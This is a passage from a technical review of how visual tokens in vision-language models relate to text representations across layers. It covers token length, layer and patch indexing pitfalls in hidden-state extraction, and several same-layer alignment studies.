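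Li and colleagues also changed the length of the visual token vectors directly. In models built like LLaVA-1.5, they inserted a normalisation layer after the connector and set its initial scale so that visual tokens had the average length of text embeddings. After full training, visual and text tokens changed direction at much more similar rates than in the unchanged model. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 62.0% with a Llama 3.2 language model. With Qwen2.5, it rose from 68.5% to 69.4% after they also corrected for the very small gradients that the small scale produces.

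This is the best evidence that length slows visual tokens down, since it comes from an intervention. It doesn't show that length is the whole cause in Krojer and colleagues' models, because Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model, which could have changed its updates. Li and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed, so the smaller gain in accuracy could be noise. They also didn't measure which text layers the visual tokens resembled.

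Fan and colleagues report that, in the models they studied, the visual tokens they call "alive" are closer in length to text states in the middle layers than to text embeddings. This is separate from the Mid-Layer Leap, because cosine similarity ignores length. It is also weaker evidence about content, because text states tend to grow longer as blocks add to them. A visual token that starts out much longer than an embedding row may well match a later layer in length, whatever it represents.

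### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict low drift. If visual tokens arrive already contextualized, the blocks should add little to them. If length is the cause, the blocks may add as much to a visual token as to a word, but with less effect on its direction. The formula of Li and colleagues assumes that updates have the same length for all tokens in a layer. Normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes the size of each step's input but not of its output. The length of the updates is therefore the first thing to measure, and measuring it requires no new training.

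| Observation in a frozen model | If visual tokens arrive contextualized | If length prevents them from turning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the updates at right angles to the token | clearly shorter for visual tokens than for text | similar for both |
| Visual tokens shortened to the length of text embeddings | drift stays low | drift rises towards that of text |
| Text embeddings stretched to the length of visual tokens | words still drift | words drift much less |

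Shortening the visual tokens isolates the effect of length most clearly at the first step. Rescaling every visual token at layer 0 leaves the normalised inputs to block 1's attention unchanged, so attention adds essentially the same update. Any extra turning at that step must therefore come from the change in length. The effect is harder to isolate at later steps because the turned tokens give the following blocks different inputs.

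None of these tests would explain the leap itself. Rescaling a visual token at layer 0 doesn't change its cosines, so it would still match text layer 8 or 16 there. One could test whether contextualization in the encoder produces that match by training connectors on the outputs of earlier encoder blocks, where patches have exchanged less information. If Krojer and colleagues are right, those visual tokens should resemble earlier text layers. The comparison would have to keep the lengths equal and use the controls for shared directions and missing layers.

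The length of the visual tokens might still contribute to the leap through training. The later blocks may get most of their information about the image from visual tokens in the middle layers. If so, and if the tokens are too long for the early blocks to change their direction, the connector has to supply vectors at layer 0 that already suit the middle layers. Training would then favour layer-0 vectors that resemble middle-layer text.

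Li and colleagues' results partly fit this idea. When they started visual tokens at the length of text embeddings, training at least doubled the scale of the added layer, and the tokens turned more slowly again before the trend levelled off. They conclude that some difference between the rates at which visual and text tokens turn may be useful. Training connectors for a frozen language model with the length of the visual tokens fixed at several values would test the idea directly. If it is right, shorter tokens should match earlier text layers at the input. If the match stays at layer 8 or 16 whatever the length, there must be another explanation, perhaps what the encoder has already done or the geometry of those layers.

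## Indexing errors in layers, positions and patches

A match between visual tokens at layer 0 and text at layer 8 means little unless the layers are numbered the same way for both. Images and phrases often go through different scripts, which may number layers differently. The July 2026 version of Krojer and colleagues' paper reports no correction to its layer numbers, but it doesn't explain how the software reads out the hidden states. The errors described here therefore still need to be ruled out, though none is known to have affected the paper's results.

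### One more state than there are blocks

Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can return a list of a model's hidden states. The list begins with the input, so it has one more entry than the model has blocks. A reply to Trenton in *Hidden states embedding tensors* points out that a model with 12 blocks gives 13 entries. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) numbers the 33 entries of a 32-block vision-language model from 0, the embedding output, to 32, the output of the final block. An entry's number is therefore the same as its layer index.

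Many researchers use hooks instead. A hook is a function that runs when a chosen part of the network finishes its computation, and it can copy the result. Software usually numbers blocks from zero, so block 2 is the third block, and a hook on its output returns entry 3 of the list. nnsight, a library for inspecting models, follows this numbering, so `h[6].output` in its documentation's GPT-2 example is the hidden state from the seventh block.

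*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) uses yet another convention, taking the hidden state that enters a layer rather than the one that leaves it. It draws a picture of this state with the model's own image generator. To do so, it takes the state at a word such as "animal", adjusts its centre and spread, and puts it in place of "thing" in a request for a photo of a thing. The table shows how much the choice between the entering and leaving states matters when the layer number is always 2.

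| What the code or paper refers to | Blocks completed | Layer index |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 of the list | 2 | 2 |
| State entering block 2, counting from zero | 2 | 2 |
| State leaving block 2, counting from zero | 3 | 3 |
| State entering block 2, counting from one | 1 | 1 |

If one script takes visual tokens from the list and another collects text states with hooks, a same-layer comparison at "layer 2" compares visual tokens from layer 2 with text states from layer 3. Both vectors have the same width, so the program runs without an error.

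Mislabeling a layer causes the largest errors near the input, where text vectors change fastest. In Qwen2-VL, the drift curve for text starts at a cosine of 0.15, so text vectors from layer 1 labeled "layer 0" would point in a very different direction from the true input.

Subtracting one from every layer number to turn list entries into block numbers can cause a worse error than not converting them. The entry for the input, 0, becomes −1, and Python, the language of most of these scripts, treats −1 as the last item in a list. The script would then read the output of the last block instead of the input.

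The order of the indices can change too. The example script *extract hidden states* for vLLM, a program that runs language models, produces an array with the position first and the layer second. An earlier version put the layer first, so a first index that used to select one layer at every position now selects one position at every layer. Hugging Face's text-generation function adds an outer index for the generated token. In a forum user's script for Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses this function, entry 2 therefore belongs to the third generated token, not to layer 2. Printing the array's shape usually reveals these mistakes.

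### What a shift of one does to the heatmap

The LatentLens index stores text from layers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and from a few later ones. If hooks on blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 collected the text, the stored states would come from layers 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17. If hooks collected the visual tokens instead, each token would come from one layer later than its label. The table gives the text layer that the heatmap would show in each case, assuming that every visual token most resembles text from its own depth and matches the nearest stored layer if its own is missing.

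| Label of the visual layer | Correct numbering | Text one layer late | Visual tokens one layer late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The shift shows in the first few rows and disappears by layer 8 because the gaps between stored layers grow. The shift alone can't turn a match with text layer 1 into a match with layer 8. That would require the visual tokens labeled 0 to come from layer 6 or later, since 6 is halfway between 4 and 8. The −1 mistake wouldn't cause this either, because tokens from the last block should match text near the end of the model.

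However, an off-by-one error in layer numbering could hide a Mid-Layer Leap. In Qwen2-VL, visual tokens at layer 0 match text layer 4, but at layer 1 they match text layer 1. If a script used hooks and labeled the first block's output "layer 0", the heatmap would show visual layer 0 matching text layer 1 and omit the match with text layer 4.

The published heatmap for Qwen2-VL is also some evidence that its layers are numbered correctly. The model's visual tokens match text from their own layer from layer 1 on, and a shift in the numbering should be visible at these early layers. This evidence may not apply to the nine frozen models, which Krojer and colleagues trained with the code for Molmo, because the paper doesn't say whether the same script read the hidden states in both cases. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens match their own layer only from about layer 8 on, where a shift of one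 layer would not be visible.

A program stuck on one text layer, as Krojer's early code was on layer 8, could match visual tokens at layer 0 to text layer 8. The same bug in the final search would make visual tokens from every depth match layer 8. The heatmap for OLMo with SigLIP rules this out, because visual tokens from later layers match other text layers. Qwen2 with SigLIP matches layer 16 at every depth, as it would if the program were stuck. Such a fault is unlikely if the same script made both heatmaps, but the constant match makes it worth testing.

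The visual and text lists of layers can also get misaligned, because the visual list starts with 0 and the text list with 1. If a plotting script labelled the text axis with the visual list, text layer 8 would appear as 4, and text layer 16 as 8. Being off by one place in the list can halve the apparent depth, which would make the leap look smaller than it is.

A method can score well even if its layers are numbered incorrectly. Schwartz trained a small classifier on hidden states to find the parts of a text that an image does not support. The correlation between its output and human annotations was 0.333 at layer 0 and between 0.365 and 0.372 at layers 16, 19, 26 and 31. The scores at these four later layers are so close that using the next layer by mistake would hardly change the result.

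Schwartz's classifier also read the state of the previous token. In the main comparison of layers, only the current token's state came from the layer under test. When he took both states from layer 16, the correlation rose by another 0.017. He trained each version only once, so part of the gain may be noise. A classifier can also learn to compensate for a mismatch between layers, which a nearest-neighbour search can't do.

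### The last layer and the final normalisation

After the last block, a language model normalises the hidden state before applying the output matrix. Software may include this step in the last entry of its list of hidden states. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that this entry does not always equal the separate output `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process that output before returning it.

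In a proposed code change, ciaoyizhen printed the two vectors for a model from the InternLM2 family and found them equal. The test in *Swin transformer hidden states (feature map) different* found them unequal for Swin, an image model. Equal vectors could both be normalised or both be unnormalised, so a better test is to multiply the last entry by the output matrix. If the result equals the model's logits, the entry is already normalised. If it equals them only when the final normalisation is applied to the entry before multiplying, the entry is the raw output of the last block.

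Normalisation affects cosine similarity because it can change a vector's direction. Many language models divide the vector by the typical size of its entries and then multiply each entry by a learned weight. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and the weights are (2, 0.5), the result points in the direction of (6, 2), whose cosine with the original is 0.82. If only the text states are normalised, a visual token that was identical to this hidden state before normalisation would get a cosine of 0.82 instead of 1.

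When using the logit lens, normalising a vector twice can change its label. Suppose the output row of "tower" is (1, 0) and that of "sky" is (0.5, 2). The vector (6, 2) scores 6 for "tower" and 7 for "sky", so the correct label is "sky". A second normalisation gives a vector in the direction of (12, 1), which scores 12 for "tower" and 8 for "sky", so the label becomes "tower".

Krojer and colleagues number the input as layer 0 and the final layer as 31 for OLMo and LLaMA3, which have 32 blocks, and as 27 for Qwen2, which has 28. In Hugging Face's list of hidden states, entry 31 of a 32-block model is the output of the 31st block, which is the second-to-last state. An example in the LatentLens README likewise uses `hidden_states[27]` as the last layer, although the list for a 28-block model ends at index 28.

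If 31 were instead the number of a hooked block, its output would be the true last state. But layer 0 would then be the output of the first block, not the input, unless the script read the input separately. The list is the simpler explanation, so the results probably leave out the output of the last block. The scores may still be changing at that point. In some OLMo pairings, the share of visual tokens with a fitting LatentLens label falls to about 53% at layer 31 and could be different one block later. Normalisation does not affect layer 31 on either reading, because it comes after the last block.

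### The same number at different depths

Even with correct numbering, layer 16 is not at the same relative depth in every model.

| Layer | Share of 28 blocks completed | Share of 32 blocks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 24 | 86% | 75% |

Layer 16 of Qwen2 is at about the same relative depth as layer 18 of OLMo, so heatmaps that line up columns by layer number compare somewhat different stages of the two models. The index doesn't store layer 14, the midpoint of Qwen2.

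This doesn't explain why visual tokens from SigLIP match layer 8 in OLMo and layer 16 in Qwen2. Adjusting for the models' different depths widens the gap, to layers 8 and 18.

For the off-the-shelf models, Krojer and colleagues plot scores against relative depth, with the input at 0 and the final layer at 1. If the layer they treat as final is actually the second-to-last, the scale is slightly off. In a 32-block model, layer 16 would be at 16/31 = 0.52 instead of 0.50, too small a difference to matter. A larger uncertainty is that two models may not do similar work at the same relative depth, and rescaling the axis can't guarantee that they do.

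### Finding visual tokens in the sequence

A script must also find the positions of the visual tokens. Many prompts begin with a start token, and some have an instruction before the image. If only a start token precedes the image, visual token 0 is at position 1. A script that ignores this offset treats the start token as the first patch and gives every other patch the state of the patch before it.

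The image itself often begins as a single placeholder in the text, which the software later expands into one position per visual token. Take the prompt "What colour is the bus?" after a start token and an image with 576 patches:

| Position | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | start token |
| 1 | image placeholder | visual token 0 |
| 2 | "What" | visual token 1 |
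| 577 | none | "What" |

If the script finds "What" at position 2 before the expansion and reads the hidden state there afterwards, it gets a patch instead of the word. If the image comes after a long instruction, a fixed block of 576 positions meant for patches could include words.

Some models insert a marker after each row of patches. If a script ignores these markers, its error grows by one position with each row. On a grid 24 patches wide, each row takes up 25 positions. Patch 300, counting from zero, is in row 12 and column 12, so it is 312 positions after the first patch. The script reads position 300 instead, which holds the patch in row 12 and column 0, half the image's width to the left.

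A similar problem arises when the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens. *The Elephant in the Question* uses the state of the word's final token. With causal masking, this is the first state that can contain information about the whole word, so a script that used the first token's state would miss the rest of the word.

Schwartz's experiments on English text suggest how much misplaced states can lower the correlation. Replacing the previous token's state with a second copy of the current token's state lowered it by at most 0.008, while shuffling the previous-token states among positions lowered it by 0.049. Shuffling did not change the states' overall statistics, so checking their average or spread would not have revealed the error.

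### From a visual token to a place in the picture

Once a script has the right visual token, it still needs the width of the grid to find the patch. For patch number n on a grid w patches wide, both counting from zero,

row = the whole part of n / w

column = n − w × row

Krojer and colleagues' CLIP and DINOv2 encoders produce grids 24 patches wide. Their SigLIP encoder takes images 384 pixels wide, enough for 27 whole patches of 14 pixels.

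| Grid width | Patch 300 | Distance from the left edge | Distance from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | row 11, column 3 | 13% | 43% |
| 24 | row 12, column 12 | 52% | 52% |

The distances refer to the patch's centre. If the width is wrong, a patch near the left edge appears in the middle of the picture, and the red box shown to the judge surrounds the wrong object. The score might fall less than expected, because the judge also accepts words that describe something outside the box.

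An error of one position is even harder to notice in the score. The box covers the eight patches around the chosen one, so it usually still includes the true patch, except when the error crosses the end of a row. On a 24-wide grid, patches 23 and 24 have consecutive numbers but lie on opposite sides of the image.

The way the software fits a photograph into a square also affects which part of it each visual token covers. Krojer and colleagues pad images for CLIP, which keeps their proportions, but squash them for SigLIP and DINOv2. Suppose a photograph is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and the software adds equal padding above and below. Each row of the CLIP grid then covers about 27 pixels of the padded square. The top three rows and the bottom three contain only padding, so 144 of the 576 visual tokens cover none of the photograph. Counting from 0, row 4 covers pixels 27 to 53 from the top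 of the original. DINOv2 has the same 24 × 24 grid, but because the image is squashed, its row 4 covers pixels 80 to 100.

Other models don't have a single grid. Kaduri (2025) describes how InternVL2 splits an image into several high-resolution tiles and adds a low-resolution copy of the whole, while LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to one fixed resolution. If each tile gave 16 × 16 visual tokens, token 300 would be at row 2, column 12 of the second tile, counting tokens, rows and columns from zero. Tokens from a tile and from the low-resolution copy could also cover the same part of the photograph.

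### Tests that catch these errors

The best check on layer numbers uses text, because the right answer is then certain. A researcher takes a phrase from the reference index, sends it through the code that normally reads visual tokens, and searches the index with the result. Every token should find its own stored copy at the same layer, with a cosine near 1. This works only under certain conditions:

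- The weights are the same as those that produced the index.
- Everything before the token is the same, including any start token, and no image comes first.
- The index contains that particular state. The cap of 20 states per vocabulary item leaves out many phrases, so it is best to choose one that the index has kept.
- Both states have had the same normalisation.

The index rounds each number to one byte, so the cosine will be slightly below 1. The search may also return a different phrase that begins with the same words. This is not an error, because its state is identical.

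The cosine matters more than the layer number in this test. Suppose the image code reads layer 9 but labels it layer 8. The nearest stored state will probably still be the right word at layer 8, so the word and layer number both look correct, but the cosine will be lower than rounding can explain, perhaps 0.95. A test that checked only the nearest state's word and layer number would miss the shift at the depths where the heatmap doesn't show it either.

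Layer 0 needs a separate test because the ready-made indices don't include it. The state at each text position must equal the token's embedding row, and the state at each visual position must equal the connector's output. Some models rescale the embeddings or add position vectors before the first block, so the same step has to be applied before comparing. The test also catches positions counted before the image placeholder was expanded, because aRecorded patch state where "What" was expected will not equal that word's embedding row. Running the same prompt with two different images of the same size also shows which positions are visual, because only their states should differ at layer 0.

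Researchers can test whether the heatmap responds to layer numbers by introducing a deliberate error. They first store every layer for a few hundred phrases, search with states from those phrases, and confirm that the matches lie on the diagonal. They then read every query one layer late, which should move the whole diagonal by one. If the diagonal doesn't move, the program is not using the layer named in the label. The test needs every layer because, with only the eight stored layers, most of the diagonal would stay in place even in a correct program.

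A blank image with one coloured square is enough to test patch indexing. The square should fill exactly one patch after resizing, and the researcher should compare the patch vectors with those of a fully blank image before the encoder's first block, because attention then spreads the difference to other patches. A square at row 11 and column 3 of the SigLIP grid should change only the vector for patch 300. Code that swaps rows and columns will compute the index as 92 instead. Repeating the test with a square drawn on a wide photograph, before any padding or squashing, checks the rest of the path from the picture to the visual token.

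## What comparisons within the same layer show

Once the layers are numbered correctly, a researcher can compare visual tokens only with text from the same layer. Several groups have done this, with results that seem to conflict. Some found that visual tokens resemble text only in the middle or late layers, while others found a resemblance from the first layer on.

### What fixing the layer controls for

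In a search across layers, one text layer can supply most of the matches because its states are more varied or because the index lacks a better layer. A same-layer comparison removes these advantages, since every candidate comes from one layer, but it doesn't remove differences between images and text within that layer. Visual tokens may share a large component that text lacks, which lowers all their cosines with words. The blocks may also add a similar vector at every position, which raises all the cosines without making an image patch of a dog any more similar to "dog" than to "cat".

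A same-layer comparison also can't detect a match with another layer, and it can't show whether the visual token or the text has moved. Suppose a visual token keeps the same direction throughout the model, while the hidden state of a fitting word turns:

| Layer | Angle between word and visual token | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80° | 0.17 |
| 4 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 8 | 25° | 0.91 |
| 16 | 50° | 0.64 |

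The same-layer cosine rises from 0.17 to 0.91 by layer 8 because the word's representation changes while the visual token's stays the same. The rise could be mistaken for the model gradually turning the patch into language. A cross-layer search would match this visual token to text layer 8 from the start. Late alignment within layers and the Mid-Layer Leap could therefore be the same fact measured in two ways.

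### Cosine similarity and separate cones

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, made one of the first such comparisons in frozen language models. They worked mainly with Vicuna-v1.5, which has 7 billion weights. In one set-up they trained a separate connector for each task, a small transformer that condenses an image, video or sound into about ten vectors. In the other they trained a single connector on many image tasks, using frozen variants of LLaVA-1.5. Their main measure averages the visual tokens of an image and the text tokens of its caption, and then compares the two averages:

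Sim(ℓ) = cos( mean of the visual tokens at layer ℓ, mean of the text tokens at layer ℓ )

Text tokens were similar to each other, as were image tokens, but the similarity between text and image tokens was only about 0.1 in Vicuna and 0.15 in the LLaVA variant. Shukor and Cord describe this as separate "narrow cones", meaning that each kind of token occupies its own small range of directions. They conclude that the connector doesn't fully translate images into text.

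However, separate cones don't rule out a translation of the content. In this example, the first two entries of each vector mark it as image or text, and the last two give its content. The patches are (4, 0, 3, 0) for a dog and (4, 0, 0, 3) for a cat. The words are (0, 4, 3, 0) for "dog" and (0, 4, 0, 3) for "cat". Centring subtracts the average patch from each patch and the average word from each word.

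| Pair | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch and cat patch | 0.64 | −1 |
| Dog patch and "dog" | 0.36 | 1 |
| Dog patch and "cat" | 0 | −1 |
| Average patch and average word | 0.22 | not defined |

The patches form one cone and the words another, and the cosine between their averages is low. Yet the dog patch is closer to the right word than to the wrong one, and after centring it matches the right word exactly. Averaging many tokens mostly keeps what they have in common, so a cosine of 0.1 between averages is weak evidence of whether individual patches resemble the words that describe them.

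To track how similarity changes with depth, Shukor and Cord measured the highest cosine similarity between any visual token and any text token of the same example. It rose most in the middle blocks and was highest in the deep layers. This measure depends on a single pair of tokens, so it can rise even if most visual tokens get no closer to the text tokens. In the single-task models, the lowest and average similarities over pairs didn't show the same rise. Shukor and Cord suggest that not all visual tokens are aligned with text, or need to be.

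They considered three explanations for why a frozen model can process images. The connector might translate images into text, the model might have separate weights that suit images, or the same weights might serve for both. They rejected the first because of the cones. To test the second, they scored each of the model's weights by combining its size with the size of its input, and kept the highest-scoring weights for each kind of data. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of image questions, 0.67 between image questions and sound captions, and 0.65 between image questions and plain text.

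Some of this overlap is expected by chance, since two random selections of 70% of the weights would overlap by 0.54, and two random halves by 0.33. Each weight also has the same size for every kind of data, which raises the overlap further. The more useful result is that the overlap hardly depends on whether the second dataset contains images, sound or text. In the LLaVA variants, it depends more on the kind of data, with about 0.6 between images and text, 0.95 between sets of images and 0.87 between sets of text.

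Shukor and Cord attribute this to the architecture. Each block first normalises its input, so visual and text tokens reach its weights as vectors of similar length. The block's outputs for the two are much more similar than their hidden states, with a cosine of 0.45 compared with 0.1 in Vicuna. The block adds these outputs to the hidden states, which turns the two cones slightly towards each other. Because it adds to the hidden states instead of replacing them, visual tokens can stay very different from text and still pass through the same computation.

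The outputs are most similar after attention, which may have a simpler cause than a match in content. If visual and text tokens both attend strongly to the start of the sequence, attention gives them much the same vector whatever the image shows. Comparing each image with the captions of other images would separate this shared similarity from similarity due to content.

Shukor and Cord also report that models with higher similarity did better on benchmarks and described fewer objects that weren't there. Part of this evidence comes from checkpoints of one training run, where many things improve together, so it doesn't show that similarity improves the answers. In the frozen models of Krojer and colleagues, visual tokens from DINOv2 were consistently interpretable, yet the captions generated from them averaged only 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP.

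### Sparse autoencoders trained on text

Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with the features of text that a sparse autoencoder had learned at each layer. A sparse autoencoder first computes an activation fᵢ(x) for each of many features, most of which should be zero for any one hidden state x. It then rebuilds x as a sum of learned vectors dᵢ, one per active feature:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + constant

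*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives a common training loss:

L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Features learned from text often correspond to recognisable topics or patterns, and researchers can describe each one from the texts that activate it.

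Their model joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it through a single linear map. They used published autoencoders for all its layers, and calculated two numbers for the N visual tokens at each layer:

```
reconstruction error  E(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ ‖h(ℓ)ᵢ − SAE(h(ℓ)ᵢ)‖²
share of features active  S(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ (active features for token i) / (all features)
```

If visual tokens consist of the same features as text, an autoencoder trained only on text should rebuild them well from a few features. A high error or a large share of active features suggests that the tokens don't match the text features. As a baseline, Venhoff and colleagues turned each of 5,000 image examples into plain text by writing the answer before the question, and measured the error and the share of active features on that text.

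They also checked whether the features had the right meaning. For each of 1,000 images, they took the three features with the strongest activation at any visual token, and GPT-4o judged whether any of the three features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. They excluded very common features, which were those active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text.

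All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, about 70% of the way through the model. (Venhoff and colleagues don't say whether they count layers from zero, so this may be layer 19 in the numbering used here.) They conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with text in earlier layers and fully mapped onto text features from that layer on. They suggest that a vision encoder's output naturally suits the middle and late layers of a language model better than the early ones.

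The length of the visual tokens could account for part of this result. The reconstruction error is a squared distance, not divided by the vector's length. A token of length 100 reconstructed with a 10% error contributes 10² = 100, while a token of length 5 that the autoencoder misses completely contributes only 5² = 25. In most models where researchers have measured it, visual tokens are much longer than text embeddings when they enter the language model. Venhoff and colleagues don't report their lengths, so a high early error might come from long vectors that point in text-like directions.

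Length can also inflate the number of active features. Suppose a feature turns on when the inner product of its direction with the hidden state exceeds 2. If their cosine is 0.1, a hidden state of length 10 gives an inner product of 1 and the feature stays off, but one of length 100 gives 10 and turns it on. Long visual tokens would then activate many weakly related features. If the same features turn on for most images, the 5% rule removes them before GPT-4o receives any description, and the third measure also falls. To see how much of the late convergence remains, one could divide each error by the squared length of its token and repeat the test with visual tokens rescaled to the length of text tokens.

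Another, smaller mismatch is that the published autoencoders were trained on Gemma-2-2b, while the experiment used its instruction-tuned version. The text baseline also went through the instruction-tuned model, so this mismatch can't explain why images fit worse than text.

Sparse autoencoders have also revealed some features common to images and text in a fine-tuned model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of features in LLaVA-1.5 most active for images of an object class with the 1% most active for text about that class. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. The study describes this analysis as exploratory and qualitative, and the overlap doesn't establish at which layer images begin to fit.

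### Images made to match a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reversed the usual procedure. They began with a word, created an image whose hidden states matched it at a chosen layer, and then checked whether the image showed the right thing. For a word w and a layer ℓ, the procedure has five steps:

1. Put the word in a user's message, record the hidden state at the word, and subtract the average for 100 other words. The result is the concept vector.
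2. Start from a plain grey image and compute its visual tokens at layer ℓ. From each one, subtract the average visual token of a grey image.
3. Combine the visual tokens into one vector, giving more weight to those most similar to the concept vector and to those near the centre of the picture.
4. Change the image to raise the cosine between this vector and the concept vector, and repeat for 600 steps.
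5. Show the finished image to GPT-5, which had no part in steps 1 to 4, and ask what it depicts.

With cᵂ for the concept vector, pᵢ for the visual tokens and b for the grey average, step 4 maximises

cos( Σ αᵢ (pᵢ − b), cᵂ )

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Left to itself, such a search often finds meaningless patterns that happen to suit one model. To avoid them, Wybitul and colleagues built the picture from layers of different resolutions, from 8 × 8 pixels to 448 × 448, and kept shifting it and adding noise. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values doesn't survive this treatment.

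The experiments covered over 100 concepts on Gemma 3 4B, at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of 34. GPT-5 gave ten answers for each image, either with a hint ("What animal is in the image?") or without one. The table gives approximate recognition rates for images made at layer 1.

| Category | Concepts | With hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 4 | over 70% | almost none |
| Animals | 10 | over 50% | 45% |
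| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 6 | over 30% | almost none |
| Objects | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| Famous people | 10 | almost none | almost none |

The animals are the best evidence, since GPT-5 named almost half of them with no help and had many animals to choose from. The figure for seasons is weaker than it looks because there are only four, so GPT-5 could score 25% by always saying "summer". Some images also contained the written word or a related one instead of a picture. These still match an image to text, but the match involves reading, and Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how often this happened.

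Recognition fell almost to zero at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered. At layers 25 and 30, about 35 to 40% of animals were recognisable without a hint, compared with roughly 15 to 25% with one. A hint should make the task easier, so this difference gives an idea of how noisy the results are when a category has ten concepts. The search settings varied by layer but were the same for layers 10 to 25, so they can't explain why layer 10 worked and layer 15 didn't. In another model, InternVL 3 8B, animals stayed recognisable through the middle layers.

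Wybitul and colleagues point out that their rates are a lower bound on alignment, because a failure may only mean that the search missed a matching image. A success proves only that some image matches the word "giraffe" at layer 1. The search could look for the best match, so ordinary photographs of giraffes might match much less well.

A second experiment used ordinary photographs, but for only two concepts. Wybitul and colleagues compared the concept vectors of "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. In Gemma, when all the patches were averaged, each word was closer to the right fruit than to the wrong one in layers 1 to 15 and 22 to 34, but closer to noise than to either fruit in layers 16 to 21. When only the single best patch was used, each word was closer to the right fruit at every layer, so the middle layers seem to disrupt the average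 more than the individual patches. In InternVL, each word was closer to the right fruit at every layer on both measures.

Krojer and colleagues cite this study as further evidence of early alignment. It supports a somewhat different claim from theirs, because it compares words and images at the same layer, while LatentLens mostly labels early visual tokens with text from middle layers. Training on images also changed Gemma 3's language model, since only the vision encoder was frozen. Gemma 3's early alignment may therefore come partly from changes in how the language model represents words.

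### Centred kernel alignment and changes with depth

Suharitdamrong and colleagues followed the visual tokens themselves from layer to layer. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of a set of tokens at two layers. Let X contain the T visual tokens of an image at one layer, one per row, and let Y contain the same tokens at another layer. With H for the matrix that subtracts the average token,

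```
K = H X Xᵀ H        L = H Y Yᵀ H
CKA = tr(K L) / √( tr(K K) · tr(L L) )
```

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. K and L contain the inner product of every pair of tokens after centring, so CKA is high when tokens that are close at one layer are also close at the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

For example, three visual tokens might each have only one entry. At the first layer the entries are −1, −1 and 2, perhaps for two patches of sky and a bird. At the second they are −1, 0 and 1, so the two patches of sky no longer have the same value. With one entry per token, CKA is the squared correlation, 3²/(6 × 2) = 0.75. If the second layer had only multiplied all three numbers by ten or added five to each, CKA would be 1.

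This makes CKA a good measure of whether the patches of an image keep their relations to one another, and it isn't sensitive to the length differences that complicate cosine drift. But it doesn't compare images with text, so it would remain 1 if all the visual tokens moved together towards the words or away from them. It also can't directly compare the patches of a photograph with the words of its caption, because it needs the same items in the same order on both sides.

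The main model in this analysis combined a SigLIP 2 encoder with the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, both fine-tuned. With visual tokens in the input sequence, their arrangement changed smoothly and mostly in the later layers. It changed abruptly in the two designs that supply visual vectors at each layer:

- In one, extra attention blocks between the language model's own blocks let the text positions read from the visual vectors, and a learned number sets how much they take in.
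- In the other, the text positions read from the visual vectors through the language model's existing attention.

Neither design passes a block's visual vectors to the next block, so the vectors of neighbouring layers need not be alike.

The researchers tested whether images approach text by projecting the hidden states of both onto the three directions in which they vary most. When visual tokens were part of the input sequence, images and text formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged in the final ones. When visual vectors were supplied at each layer, images stayed apart from text at every depth. The merging is evidence of late alignment, but it was judged by eye from only three of hundreds of directions. Images and text can also overlap in such a plot because the last blocks add a similar component to every hidden state, even if patches showing a dog are no closer to the word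 "dog" than before.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also measured how much fine spatial detail the visual tokens contained. In the input sequence, this detail increased through the early and middle layers, especially for documents and charts, and dropped sharply at the end. They suggest that the model merges fine details into more general representations there.

A model can do without this merging for many tasks. On most benchmarks, the design that uses the existing attention came close to the usual one, although its visual vectors never joined the text. It fell clearly behind on reading text in images and on video. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suspect that the model reads better when visual vectors move closer to the text. The reason could instead be that only the usual design lets patches exchange information inside the language model.

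### Early or late alignment

The table sets out the conflict. It includes the embedding lens, because at layer 0 that lens is itself a same-layer comparison.

| Study | Language model | Weights | Measure | Where images fit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and Cord | Vicuna 7B | frozen | highest cosine | increasingly with depth |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | frozen | autoencoder | around layer 18 of 26 |
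| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | trained on images | centred cosine | layer 1, but not 15 to 20 |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | fine-tuned | three-dimensional plot | final layers |
| Krojer and colleagues | OLMo 7B | frozen | embedding lens | partly at layer 0 |

Freezing the language model doesn't explain the conflict between early and late alignment, because both appear in frozen models and in models trained on images. Shukor and Cord made a more direct comparison by training LLaVA-1.5 with and without a frozen language model. Similarity between images and text was higher when the language model could change, but the tokens followed much the same pattern across layers in both versions.

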